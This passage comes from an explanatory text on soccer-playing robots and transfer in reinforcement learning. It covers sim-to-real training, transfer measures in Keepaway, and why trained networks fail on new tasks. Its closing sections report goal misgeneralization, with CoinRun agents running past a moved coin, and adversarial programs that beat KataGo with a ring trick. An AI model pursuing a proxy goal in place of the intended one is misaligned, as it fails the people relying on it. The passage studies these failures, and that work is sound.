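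The network learned entirely in a simulator. Haarnoja and colleagues then ran it on physical robots without further training, a step roboticists call *sim-to-real*. To prepare, they had measured how a real motor responds under a known load and adjusted the simulated motors to match.

Like the RoboCup teams, the researchers varied the simulator at random. In each attempt, the floor had a different grip, the joint readings were off by up to 2.9 degrees, the sensor readings arrived 10 to 50 milliseconds late, and the robot carried an extra load of up to half a kilogram, a seventh of its own weight. They also shoved the simulated robot every one to three seconds. Policies trained with neither the variation nor the shoves fell over every step or two on the real robot and never scored. But the researchers varied only a few things, because too much variation can produce an overcautious policy that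 performs worse everywhere.

This method prepares a network for differences its makers thought of and could express as a range, such as floor grip. No setting in this simulator replaced the ball with a different object or the game with a different task.

The ball itself also needs care, as Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots*, found with a larger robot, the Unitree G1. They dropped and rolled a real ball on hard ground and on a soccer field, then adjusted the simulated ball until it moved in the same way. They also added errors to the simulated positions of ball and goal, which grew with distance and speed. Then they left out one measure at a time and counted goals on the real robot:

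| Training | Goals on hard ground | Goals on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures | 39 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Without matching the ball's physics | 33 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Without errors in the positions | 23 of 45 | 20 of 45 |

A small difference in how the ball rolled halved the number of goals on grass. The task was otherwise the same, so a soccer policy can be sensitive to details that a human player would adjust to within a few kicks.

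### How well the OP3 played

To test how well the skills carried over from simulation to a real robot, Haarnoja and colleagues laid the OP3 face down and gave it ten seconds to get up and score. It scored in 29 of 50 attempts on the real pitch (58 per cent) and 35 of 50 in simulation (70 per cent). The real robot got up and reached the ball every time. With only 50 attempts each, chance could account for the gap.

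They also compared the network's movements with the hand-written controllers available for the robot. The percentages come from unrounded measurements:

| Movement | Hand-written | Learned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 181% faster |
| Turning | 41° per second | 163° per second | 302% faster |
| Getting up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 63% less time |
| Kicking from a standstill | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 3% slower |
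| Kicking after a run-up | Not possible | 2.77 m/s | 34% faster than the hand-written kick |

These margins are large partly because the hand-written controllers were weak. They play back fixed movements without correcting for what happens, and the kick does not adjust to the ball's position. Researchers elsewhere had tuned walking controllers of the kind that top RoboCup teams use, and on a simulated OP3 these walked at 0.45 metres per second and turned at 115 degrees per second. The learned policy beats those speeds by about 27 and 42 per cent, even though the simulated robot had unrealistically strong motors. Its speed also carried some risk of falling. In the turning test it fell in 3 of 13 trials, while the hand-written controller, which the researchers had tuned to stay upright, completed ten in a row.

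The physical robots needed a lot of upkeep. Their hip joints worked loose, and the policy was so sensitive to battery level that the robots could play for only five to ten minutes per charge.

### Tactics nobody programmed

The robot learned some behaviour that nobody had programmed. To turn quickly, it spins on the corner of one foot, a movement that would be difficult to program by hand. It also learned to defend. In ten trials, the researchers put a motionless opponent next to the ball, and each time the robot walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, where it could block a shot, before going for the ball. When they moved the opponent away from the ball, the robot went straight to the ball. Some RoboCup teams program this defensive tactic by hand.

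When an opponent stood in its path, the robot walked around the opponent in all ten trials and scored in nine. It took about 30 short steps to approach an opponent that had the ball, but about 20 longer ones when the ball was free. Human defenders shorten their steps to react faster, but Haarnoja and colleagues say the robot's reason is unclear. It may simply have moved more slowly to stay between the ball and the goal.

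The network's internal estimates of future reward follow the same pattern. When the opponent is near the ball, the estimates are higher for positions that block a shot, and when the opponent is far away, they are higher for positions from which the robot can shoot.

The opponents stood still in all these tests, so the tests show that the robot responds to where an opponent is but reveal much less about how it handles one that moves cleverly. Even so, the researchers had specified only that conceding a goal is bad, and the robot found a sensible way to prevent it. People who see soccer robots as a step towards general ability can fairly point to this. But reinforcement learning found these tactics by searching for ways to increase the soccer reward, and each is useful only for that.

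### Why the network can do nothing else

Suppose someone wants the OP3 to push a cardboard box to the edge of the pitch. The robot is physically able to do this, and the task resembles moving a ball, but none of the 267 numbers describes a box. The person could stick markers on the box and enter its position in place of the ball's. The robot would then presumably walk up to the box and kick it towards the goal, as it would a ball.

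There is also no way to tell the network to do anything else. It has no command for walking, so to measure walking speed, Haarnoja and colleagues put the robot near its own goal and the ball at the far end, and measured its speed on the way. To test how fast it gets up, they had to lay it on the floor. At best, giving the network a false position for the goal would make the robot kick in a new direction. Even that might not work, because the two goals were always the same distance apart in training and the network never practised with one of them moved.

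Adding inputs for boxes and commands would not solve the problem on its own. Training changes a network's weights only in ways that raise its reward, and every term in the reward concerned playing soccer, staying upright or protecting the robot. A network that received the words "push the box" throughout this training would have had no reason to connect them with pushing boxes. The researchers could write a reward for that job and train again, but this would produce a new network. (Why even networks with suitable inputs usually fail at new tasks is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

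The same limits apply to other roles in soccer. The network cannot pass, because it has no input for a teammate. It would make a poor goalkeeper, because it lost reward for every moment it spent in the goal area. Haarnoja and colleagues trained new networks for two-against-two games. In these early experiments, the robots learned to leave the ball to a closer teammate, but they moved less nimbly than the one-against-one players.

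### Which parts another task could use

Much of what the OP3 learned is not specific to soccer. A robot that carries parcels also has to keep its balance when bumped, turn quickly and get up after a fall. The project reused one of these skills. Researchers trained a network to get up, using a reward that did not involve a ball, and then built that behaviour into the soccer-playing network.

In the finished network, though, balance and soccer share the same weights. The robot places its feet according to its posture, the ball and the opponent, as its varying step length shows. So nobody can cut out the balancing part and install it in a parcel robot. Engineers could start training a new network from the old one, or have it copy the old one for a while, but they would still have to train it.

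Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, built a soccer policy in which the more general part is separate. They first trained a network to imitate about two and a half hours of recorded human soccer movements on a Unitree G1. Then they compressed its ability into two smaller networks. One of them, the *prior*, looks only at the state of the robot's body and proposes a plausible next movement, written as a short list of numbers. The other, the *decoder*, turns such a list into targets for the 29 joints. Shao and colleagues froze both and trained a new network to adjust the proposals for soccer:

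$$z = z_{\text{prior}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{task}}$$

The decoder receives the combined list $z$. The fixed number $\alpha$ limits how far the soccer network can depart from the proposed movement. Only the soccer network receives the ball's position, so in principle someone could replace it with a network for another task and keep the rest. Shao and colleagues did not try this, and the decoder might lack the movements the new task requires, because it learned only from soccer.

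Their policy can walk, dribble, trap and kick on command. They compared each skill in simulation and on the real robot, with 20 real trials per skill:

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Walking: error in speed | 19% | 22% |
| Walking: error in direction | 5.9° | 13.7° |
| Dribbling: error in ball speed | 9% | 30% |
| Kicking: error in ball speed | 8% | 47% |
| Kicking: error in direction | 4.1° | 10.4° |
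| Trapping: distance the ball rolls on | 0.31 m | 1.07 m |

The robot controlled its own speed almost as well in reality as in simulation, but it controlled the ball's speed much less well. Shao and colleagues suspect this is because their simulated ball is rigid, while a real one deforms when a foot hits it. The robot's walking also became less accurate in direction, so the contrast is not perfect. Still, it suggests that general movement transfers to new conditions better than the parts of the skill that depend on the ball.

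### Cameras, larger robots and several skills

The OP3 depended on motion capture, so it could play in only one room. DeepMind's researchers also trained a version that used the robot's own camera, using a detailed visual reconstruction of their laboratory. This version scored all ten penalties in simulation and six of ten in reality, with three more hitting the post. According to Wang and colleagues, a fuller DeepMind system from 2024 still needed a resource-intensive visual model of each place where the robot would play.

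Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving their T1 policy a detected ball position instead of a picture. They recorded the robot watching a ball for about an hour, measured how often and how badly its detector went wrong, and reproduced those errors in the simulator. In training, the policy received the ball's position only about 90 per cent of the time when the ball was in view, and the position became less accurate with distance. The robot could then play on grass, soil, asphalt and paving stones without having trained there. It could also kick rolling balls, although it succeeded less often when they moved faster than about half a metre per second. To deal with bad sensing, Xu and colleagues instead trained a "teacher" network that received the ball's exact position, then a "student" that had to match the teacher's actions using noisy and delayed positions.

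In *DAVIS*, Jin, Huo and colleagues (2026) used no separate ball detector. Their robot, the Noetix E1, has a head-mounted depth camera that measures the distance to each point in view. The network receives a depth image of 168 by 80 points and recent readings from the joints and balance sensors, and controls all 25 joints, including the two that move the head. With the head fixed, the robot kept losing sight of the ball and almost never succeeded.

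A depth image removes one of the OP3's limits, because a chair on the pitch would appear in the network's input. But the network learned to compress each image into 32 numbers and work out from them where the ball is and, for shooting, where the goal is. When Jin and colleagues disabled the part of the network that does this, success in simulation fell to zero. A network that was never trained to distinguish a chair from a table is unlikely to do so just because both are in the image, so the limit now lies more in the training than in the sensors.

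Other researchers have relaxed the limit on instructions. *SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network for the E1 that can trap, dribble and shoot. One of the network's inputs is a list with an entry for each skill, set to 1 for the requested skill and 0 for the others. The values shift gradually when the robot changes skills. The network can follow only these few instructions, because the list has no entry for anything else.

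Combining even these related skills was difficult. A standard method that trains one network on all of them completed a long sequence of trapping, dribbling and shooting in 27 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 82 per cent for SkillX. Ye and colleagues gave each skill its own recorded human movements to imitate and its own estimate of future reward. When the skills shared one estimate, success fell to 65 per cent. On the real robot, their network succeeded in 8 of 10 trials each at dribbling and shooting. It succeeded in 7 of 10 at changing direction while dribbling and 6 of 10 at dribbling and then shooting, with a person telling it when to switch.

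The tests behind the following results differ too much to rank the systems, but they show how far soccer policies have come on real robots:

| Work | Robot | How it locates the ball | What one network does | Results on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | OP3 | Motion capture | Plays one against one | Got up and scored in 29 of 50 |
| Wang and colleagues | Booster T1 | Camera | Finds the ball, chases it and shoots | Scored in about 80–90% from the front of the field, 60–70% from the back |
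| Kong and colleagues | Unitree G1 | Camera and laser scanner | Shoots | Scored in 75 of 90 |
| Jin and colleagues | Noetix E1 | Depth camera | Shoots or dribbles (a separate network for each) | Scored in 87 of 147; dribbled successfully in 58 of 84 |
| Ye and colleagues | Noetix E1 | Motion capture in the scored tests | Traps, dribbles and shoots on command | Succeeded in 29 of 40 across four tasks |
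| Shao and colleagues | Unitree G1 | Motion capture | Walks, dribbles, traps and kicks on command | Kicked in the right direction in 70–95%, depending on the situation |

The newer robots are larger, and several no longer need a room full of cameras. Their policies cover more of the game but still mostly rely on people for decisions that the OP3's network made itself. For example, an operator steered Jin and colleagues' dribbling robot with a joystick, while the OP3's network chose when to defend and when to attack.

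None of the six groups in the table reports testing its trained soccer network on a task outside soccer. The closest example is Shao and colleagues' walking command, which makes the robot walk at a requested speed and direction while the network's ball inputs are set to zero. Walking on command would be useful for almost any mobile robot.

Ye and colleagues also used their training method without a ball. They removed it from the inputs and the rewards, and trained a network to perform movements such as saluting, standing on one leg and kicking backwards. They published pictures of these movements but no success rates. As with AlphaZero, this is evidence about the learning method, since saluting and dribbling were learned by different networks. Even with a shared method, people have to do much of the work of adding each skill. Jin and colleagues write that every new skill in their system still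 needs its own hand-tuned rewards and training schedule, and that automating this is the harder of their two remaining problems.

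## How transfer between tasks is measured

*Transfer* is the effect that learning one task has on the performance or learning speed of another. The usual experiment compares two learners on the same *target task*, one that starts from scratch and one that has already practised a different *source task*. For example, a soccer robot's balance would transfer to carrying parcels if a network that had learned to balance while playing soccer then learned to carry parcels faster, or ended up carrying them better, than a network that started with random settings.

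### Comparing two learning curves

Suppose a program that is learning to keep a soccer ball away from opponents can hold it for 8 seconds at first. It improves steadily to 12 seconds over 30 hours of training and then stops improving. Another program, which has practised an easier drill, also starts at 8 seconds but reaches 12 after only 10 hours. Researchers could compare these two invented programs in four ways:

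| Measure | What it compares | Result over 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting performance | How well each does before any training on the target task | No gain |
| Final performance | How well each does once it stops improving | No gain |
| Time to a threshold | How long each takes to reach a set level, here 12 seconds | 10 hours instead of 30 |
| Area ratio | The areas under the two learning curves | A gain of 13 per cent |

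A learning curve plots performance against training time, so the area under it grows with both the speed of learning and the level reached. The area ratio is

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{transfer}} - A_{\text{scratch}}}{A_{\text{scratch}}}$$

The program that starts from scratch holds the ball for an average of 10 seconds over 30 hours, which gives an area of 300. The other averages 10 seconds for the first 10 hours and 12 seconds for the remaining 20, which gives 340. The ratio of the difference to the first area is 40/300, or 0.13. If the researchers watched for 60 hours, each area would grow by 360 and the ratio would fall to 0.06, although neither program had learned any differently.

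Because of this dependence on the length of the experiment, Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, preferred to measure how long a learner took to reach a threshold level of performance. They also rejected final performance as a measure, since it can be hard to tell when a program has finished learning. Measuring time to a threshold requires researchers to choose the threshold, and they set theirs high enough that no learner passed it at the start and low enough that most reached it eventually.

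The names of the measures vary. In *An Introduction to Inter-task Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor and Stone call a gain in starting performance a "jumpstart". They define the "transfer ratio" as the total reward collected with transfer divided by the total without it, which would be 1.13 in the example. In *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) use "transfer ratio" for the ratio of final performances, which would be 1.

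Transfer is *near* when the two tasks are very similar and *far* when they have little visibly in common. There is no agreed border between near and far transfer. Taylor and Stone give a clear example of far transfer. Mikhail Tal, a world chess champion, noticed that ice hockey players often stayed near the goal even when the puck was far away, and he tried placing his pieces around the enemy king before they threatened anything. Transfer is *negative* when earlier learning makes the new task slower to learn or leaves the learner worse at it.

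### A soccer drill with an extra player

Taylor and colleagues measured transfer in Keepaway, a drill from RoboCup's simulated soccer. Three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers on a square field 25 metres across. A round ends when a taker wins the ball or the ball leaves the field. Only the keeper with the ball learns, while the other keepers and the takers follow simple hand-written rules. The learning keeper can hold the ball, pass to the nearest teammate or pass to the second nearest, basing its choice on 13 distances and angles between the players and the centre of the field.

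For each choice, the program estimates how many more time steps the team will keep the ball. It then corrects the estimate in light of what happens:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r + Q_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the number of steps before the next choice, $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the estimate for that choice, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the program's estimate for a pass was 60 more steps, but the pass took 10 steps and the estimate for the next choice is 70, the total is 10 + 70 = 80. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the estimate for the pass rises from 60 to 62.

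The target task has four keepers and three takers, which gives the keeper 19 numbers to consider and four choices. The third taker also changes the tactics. Two takers have to go for the ball to win it, which leaves nobody to block passes in the smaller drill but leaves one taker free to do so in the larger one.

A program trained on the smaller drill stores its estimates as a large table of weights, which has no entries for the extra players. Taylor and colleagues therefore wrote a *mapping* by hand. It matches every number and every choice in the larger drill to the most similar one in the smaller drill. Most have an obvious counterpart, and the new ones share a counterpart with an old one:

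| Four against three | Three against two |
|---|---|
| Hold the ball | Hold the ball |
| Pass to the nearest teammate | Pass to the nearest teammate |
| Pass to the second-nearest teammate | Pass to the second-nearest teammate |
| Pass to the third-nearest teammate | Pass to the second-nearest teammate |
| Distance to the third-nearest teammate | Distance to the second-nearest teammate |
| Distance to the third-nearest taker | Distance to the second-nearest taker |

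They copied the weights across according to this mapping and filled the remaining blank entries with the average of the copied ones. At first, the keeper assigns the same value to a pass to its third-nearest teammate as to a pass to its second-nearest, and it has to learn the difference.

### How much time the practice saved

The threshold was an average of 11.5 seconds of possession over 1,000 rounds. These are the average training times in hours of simulated play, with the savings worked out from them:

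| Practice rounds | Time on smaller drill | Time on larger drill | Total time | Saved on larger drill | Saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.84 | 30.84 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.03 | 24.99 | 25.02 | 19% | 19% |
| 250 | 0.67 | 16.98 | 17.65 | 45% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 2.75 | 16.95 | 19.70 | 45% | 36% |
| 3,000 | 9.67 | 9.12 | 18.79 | 70% | 39% |
| 6,000 | 21.65 | 8.56 | 30.21 | 72% | 2% |

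After 3,000 practice rounds of the smaller drill, the keepers learned the larger one in 9.12 hours instead of 30.84, a saving of 70 per cent, or 39 per cent if the practice time is counted. The 70 per cent figure is right if the keepers needed the smaller drill anyway or could use it to learn several other tasks, because the practice then added no extra time. If they practised only to prepare for the larger drill, the practice time has to count, and 6,000 rounds were almost worthless because the second 3,000 took 12 hours and saved about half an hour.

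The practice barely improved starting performance. In their first rounds of the larger drill, keepers without it held the ball for 8.46 seconds. Those with 1,000 practice rounds held it for 8.92 seconds, a difference that chance could explain, and those with 6,000 held it for 9.24 seconds. A test of starting performance alone would have missed nearly all the transfer. Similarly, a soccer robot's network that fails completely at a new task may still learn it faster because of its earlier training, but only further training would show this.

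Ten practice rounds, which last less than two minutes in total, cut the learning time by almost six hours. Much of the benefit of short practice came from filling the blank entries with a sensible average, which had little to do with soccer. With that step, 100 rounds of practice reduced the learning time to 17.71 hours, compared with 25.68 hours without it. After 3,000 rounds the step hardly mattered, because the keepers had filled most of the useful entries through experience.

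The measured savings also depend on how well the keepers that learn from scratch perform, so a large gain from transfer can partly reflect poor tuning of those keepers. In the main experiments, the keepers tried a random action 1 per cent of the time. When Taylor and colleagues raised this to 5 per cent, keepers learned the larger drill from scratch in 17.57 hours, slightly faster than any of the practised keepers in the table once practice time is included. At the new setting, 1,000 rounds of practice still reduced the time to 12.84 hours, or about 15.6 with the practice included, but the total saving was 11 per cent instead of 36.

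### Knight Joust and Giveaway

Knight Joust is a game on a 25-by-25 grid, with no ball or teammates. The player tries to cross the grid without being caught by an opponent, and can step forward or make a knight's jump to the left or right. The program earns 20 points for each step forward, nothing for a jump, and another 20 for reaching the far side.

Taylor and colleagues expected the player to learn to go forward when it could and jump aside when it had to, much as a keeper should hold the ball until a taker comes close and then pass. They therefore matched stepping forward to holding the ball, and jumping to passing. They also matched the distance to the opponent to the distance to the nearest taker, and the player's two angles of view to the angles of the passing lanes. The other 15 numbers describing the larger Keepaway drill had no counterpart.

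A computer can play 50,000 games of Knight Joust in about 20 seconds. After this training, keepers learned four-against-three Keepaway in an average of 18.90 hours instead of 30.84, a reduction of 39 per cent, although the times varied much more between trials. Taylor and Stone say that people constructed Knight Joust by hand as a source task, and the mapping already specified how the two tasks correspond, so the result is weaker evidence of far transfer than it appears. The researchers also filled blank entries with an average in this experiment, which may explain part of the gain.

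In another experiment, the keepers first practised Giveaway, which has the same field, players and choices as three-against-two Keepaway but rewards them for losing the ball as fast as possible. After 3,000 rounds, they took 32.94 hours to learn the larger Keepaway drill, about two hours longer than without practice. Taylor and colleagues call this negative transfer statistically significant, but the averages, spreads and 30 trials they report give a *t*-statistic of about 1.1, below the usual threshold of about 2. The slowdown could be due to chance, but Giveaway clearly helped less than Knight Joust, although it looks far more like Keepaway. For these learners, transfer depended more on whether similar situations called for similar choices than on whether the games looked alike.

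### Who finds the connection

In all these experiments, people picked the source task and wrote the mapping. The mapping did not have to be perfect. When Taylor and colleagues deliberately matched the new pass to the action of holding the ball, 3,000 practice rounds still reduced the learning time to 10.33 hours. But the keepers needed some mapping to use their earlier learning, and their program could not produce one.

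According to Taylor and Stone, a program that transfers knowledge by itself would have to choose a suitable earlier task, work out how that task relates to the new one, and then use the old knowledge. When they wrote, no method could reliably do all three.

Some programs could work out, at least partly, how one task maps onto another. *Autonomous Inter-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor, 2008) describes a program that compared how each action changed the situation in two tasks and matched the actions with similar effects. People still had to specify which numbers described the same player. Another program, MASTER, did not need this help. It built a rough model of how one task works and tested possible mappings against recorded experience from both tasks. But it tried every possible mapping, and as Taylor and Stone note, the computation this takes grows exponentially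 with the number of inputs and actions.

### Moving soccer software to a new robot

A robot's body can change while its task stays the same. Taylor and colleagues simulated a mild change of this kind by making players pass harder and less accurately. Keepers that passed this way took 54.15 hours to learn the larger drill from scratch, but 24.17 hours after 3,000 rounds of the smaller drill with accurate passing.

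In 2025 and 2026, many RoboCup teams switched from the Nao robot to robots from Booster Robotics. According to B-Human's *Open Research Challenge*, the Standard Platform League had used the Nao for more than 17 years, and the Nao's manufacturer no longer exists. The Booster K1 is about twice the size of a Nao and more than three times as heavy.

Hasselbring and colleagues describe which parts of B-Human's software survived the move, and the team's online documentation adds some details:

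| Part of the software | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Estimating where the robot, the ball and the other players are | Kept, with a few settings adjusted |
| Finding the lines and markings on the field | Kept |
| Choosing positions and passes | Kept and extended for larger teams |
| Detecting the ball and other robots | Replaced with a newly trained network |
| Calculating the position of the feet from the joint angles, and the reverse | Rewritten for the new body |
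| Walking, kicking and getting up | Learned anew |

The parts that B-Human kept deal mainly with the game. The meaning of a field line and what makes a good pass don't depend on the robot's height. But the ball and players looked different in the new league, and the K1's wide-angle camera stretches objects near the edge of the picture, so B-Human had to train a new detector and correct its output for the distortion.

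Learned movements are tied to the body they were trained on. B-Human's *RL Walking* says the inputs to the team's walking networks include the angle and speed of every leg joint, in a fixed order. The Nao and the Booster both have 12 leg joints, but the Nao's list begins with a hip joint that turns and tilts the leg at once, while the Booster has separate joints for these movements. A network trained on one robot would respond wrongly to the other's joint readings, and it would have learned to balance a body with a different weight and proportions.

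The training method transferred between robots more easily than the trained networks did. Röfer and colleagues adapted a training program published by Booster and used it to teach both the K1 and the larger T1 to walk, kick and get up. In *Booster Lab* (2026), researchers developed a training procedure for running on the T1, replaced the parts specific to that robot, such as the model of its motors, and obtained a policy that let the K1 run stably.

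The HTWK Robots from Leipzig followed a similar path with more help from the manufacturer. They received their first Booster robots in April 2025, moved their Nao software across and won a RoboCup title on 20 July, beating a Chinese team 11–0 in the final, according to idw's *Robot soccer* (2025). The press release says they also taught the robots to walk, stand up and shoot. Yet about half a year later the team still used Booster's default walking, and its ball detector was a Booster demonstration program, according to Tilgner and colleagues. Tilgner lists Booster as an employer in the paper. Hamburg's team also relied on others' motion control when it borrowed a T1 at a 2025 tournament, though it adapted the rest of its software, according to Bit-Bots' *German Open 2025* (2025).

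People adapted the software in every case. B-Human's 2026 member list names 17 students, two doctoral students and two leaders, and they had the new robots for less than six months before RoboCup. They knew that the hip on one robot corresponds to the hip on the other, and they decided which code to keep. The software did not find this correspondence itself, just as the Keepaway program did not find its own mapping.

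Nobody has measured how much time the old code saved, which would require a comparison with equally able people who started without any code. Match results don't show this either. B-Human won its first tournament with the K1 in March 2026, beating HTWK 6–1 in the final of the Middle Division, according to DFKI's *New Robots, New League* (2026). Both teams had been strong with the Nao, but their members brought experience as well as code to the new robots.

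### Transfer in people

People's skills also transfer less than one might expect. In the nineteenth century, many teachers believed that Latin and geometry strengthened the mind for other work. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested such claims in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). They had people practise judging the areas of rectangles and then tested them on larger areas and other shapes. The improvement carried over only partly, even to these similar tasks. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements, and the Keepaway mapping is in effect a list of such elements.

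More recent studies have tested whether training in chess, music or memory produces far transfer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) summarizes several meta-analyses in which Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled the results of these studies. On average, chess lessons raised children's scores in school subjects and mental tests by about 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. Music lessons raised them by about 0.16. Training children's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improved their performance on similar memory tasks by about 0.46 but on other abilities by only 0.12.

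Even these small gains probably overstate far transfer. Most of the chess studies compared pupils who had lessons with pupils who did nothing new, so the excitement of a new activity or the extra attention could have raised scores. In the better-designed studies, where the comparison group did a different activity, the benefits of chess and music shrank towards zero. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer is rare at best.

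People count as general because they can learn each new task in a reasonable time, which is close to what Chollet means by skill-acquisition efficiency. They would hardly qualify if generality required one practised skill to transfer to other tasks. A chess master who takes up bookkeeping starts more or less as a beginner, but can become competent within months and could then learn to drive or cook. The chess training didn't create this ability to learn, and its failure to improve bookkeeping doesn't show that the ability is missing.

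Language is one reason people learn quickly. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, who gave people a solved problem and later a second one that they could solve in a similar way. In the best-known version, the first problem describes a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. The second asks how a doctor can destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. Most people did not see the connection on their own. When the experimenters told them to use a strategy like the earlier one, 90 per cent found the solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. People often need someone to point out that two tasks are related, as the Keepaway keepers did, but a sentence is enough for them to work out the detailed mapping themselves.

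Prior knowledge helps too. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues changed how a simple game looked so that players could no longer recognise things such as ladders and enemies. Some of these changes increased the time people needed to finish the game from about two minutes to more than twenty.

A child who starts chess lessons has already spent years learning to move, talk and deal with other people, and a few months of chess add little to that. The chess and music studies measure the effect of one more skill, so they leave open how much all the earlier learning together helps a child learn the next task faster. A soccer policy that begins with random settings has none of this earlier learning.

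## Why training on one task seldom produces ability at others

A soccer policy can use in another task only what it learned in soccer training. A network trained on one task usually fails at a second, even when its inputs suit the new task. Researchers have worked out the reasons mainly in video games and board games, where they can change one detail at a time and see what stops working.

### Regularities that hold only in training

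Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, whether or not it would make sense elsewhere. In the video game Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position indicates the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that trained networks rely on the position of the computer's paddle, so they play worse when someone hides it or changes how it moves. Tools that highlight which parts of the picture affect a network's choices don't expose this shortcut, because they mark the ball as well as both paddles.

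An older experiment used Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained networks on the standard game with A3C, a common reinforcement learning method, and tested them on altered versions without further training. They compared these networks with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect (a ball bounces when it meets a paddle, for example) and uses them to plan. These are the average scores:

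| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and labelled objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A3C, a network that received only the picture, scored almost nothing when the paddle was a few pixels higher. It had learned which way to move in familiar pictures, which did not include these. The Schema Network could plan in every version because its rules about balls and paddles still held. However, the comparison lacks A3C's score on the standard game, so nobody can tell how far A3C's performance fell, and 200,000 frames of training is a thousandth of the usual amount for Atari games.

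Blüml and colleagues used networks trained on the full 200 million frames and mostly made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. Ordinary people who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard training methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. The researchers picked 15 changes that most networks had already handled badly, so these are not a fair sample. But every method also did clearly worse across a wider set of about 30 changes, so the 2017 result still holds.

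### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

A network sometimes keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The networks still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

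In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained network picked up the coin in 59 per cent of the altered levels. This was only slightly better than a program that kept moving right and jumped at random, which picked it up in 55.5 per cent because the coin often lay in its path.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, networks learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered.

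More varied training can settle such questions. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the networks became much better at seeking it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes networks that learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the wrong goal can survive training if the levels that expose it are too rare. Suppose the total reward for a level is between 0 and 1, and that "go right" and "get the coin" call for different actions in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that always goes right loses reward only on those levels, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below that of the best policy. If one level in a thousand has a misplaced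 coin, the shortfall is at most 0.001. Real training stops before it reaches the best policy, and a policy with the wrong goal may already be close enough to the best one for training to stop there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest having a second program pick the training levels where the policy performs furthest below the best possible result. In theory this removes the problem, but in their experiments it sometimes only reduced it. The method also requires a simulator that can produce levels that expose the problem, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

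### Go programs that lose to odd play

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no search, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, reports that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps.

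The winning trick is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around an enemy group and then capture the whole ring. Human players can copy the trick, and a beginner can be taught to defend against it in a few words. KataGo's developer, in a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*, attributes the weakness to how rarely ring-shaped groups come up when the program plays itself. It gets too little experience with them, and what it learns about other large groups doesn't carry over well enough.

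Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair this:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attack stopped working, but in 2024 a retrained attacker still won 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move.
- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the earlier attackers. A newly trained attacker then won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 steps of search, after less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender's training had taken.
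- They trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too.

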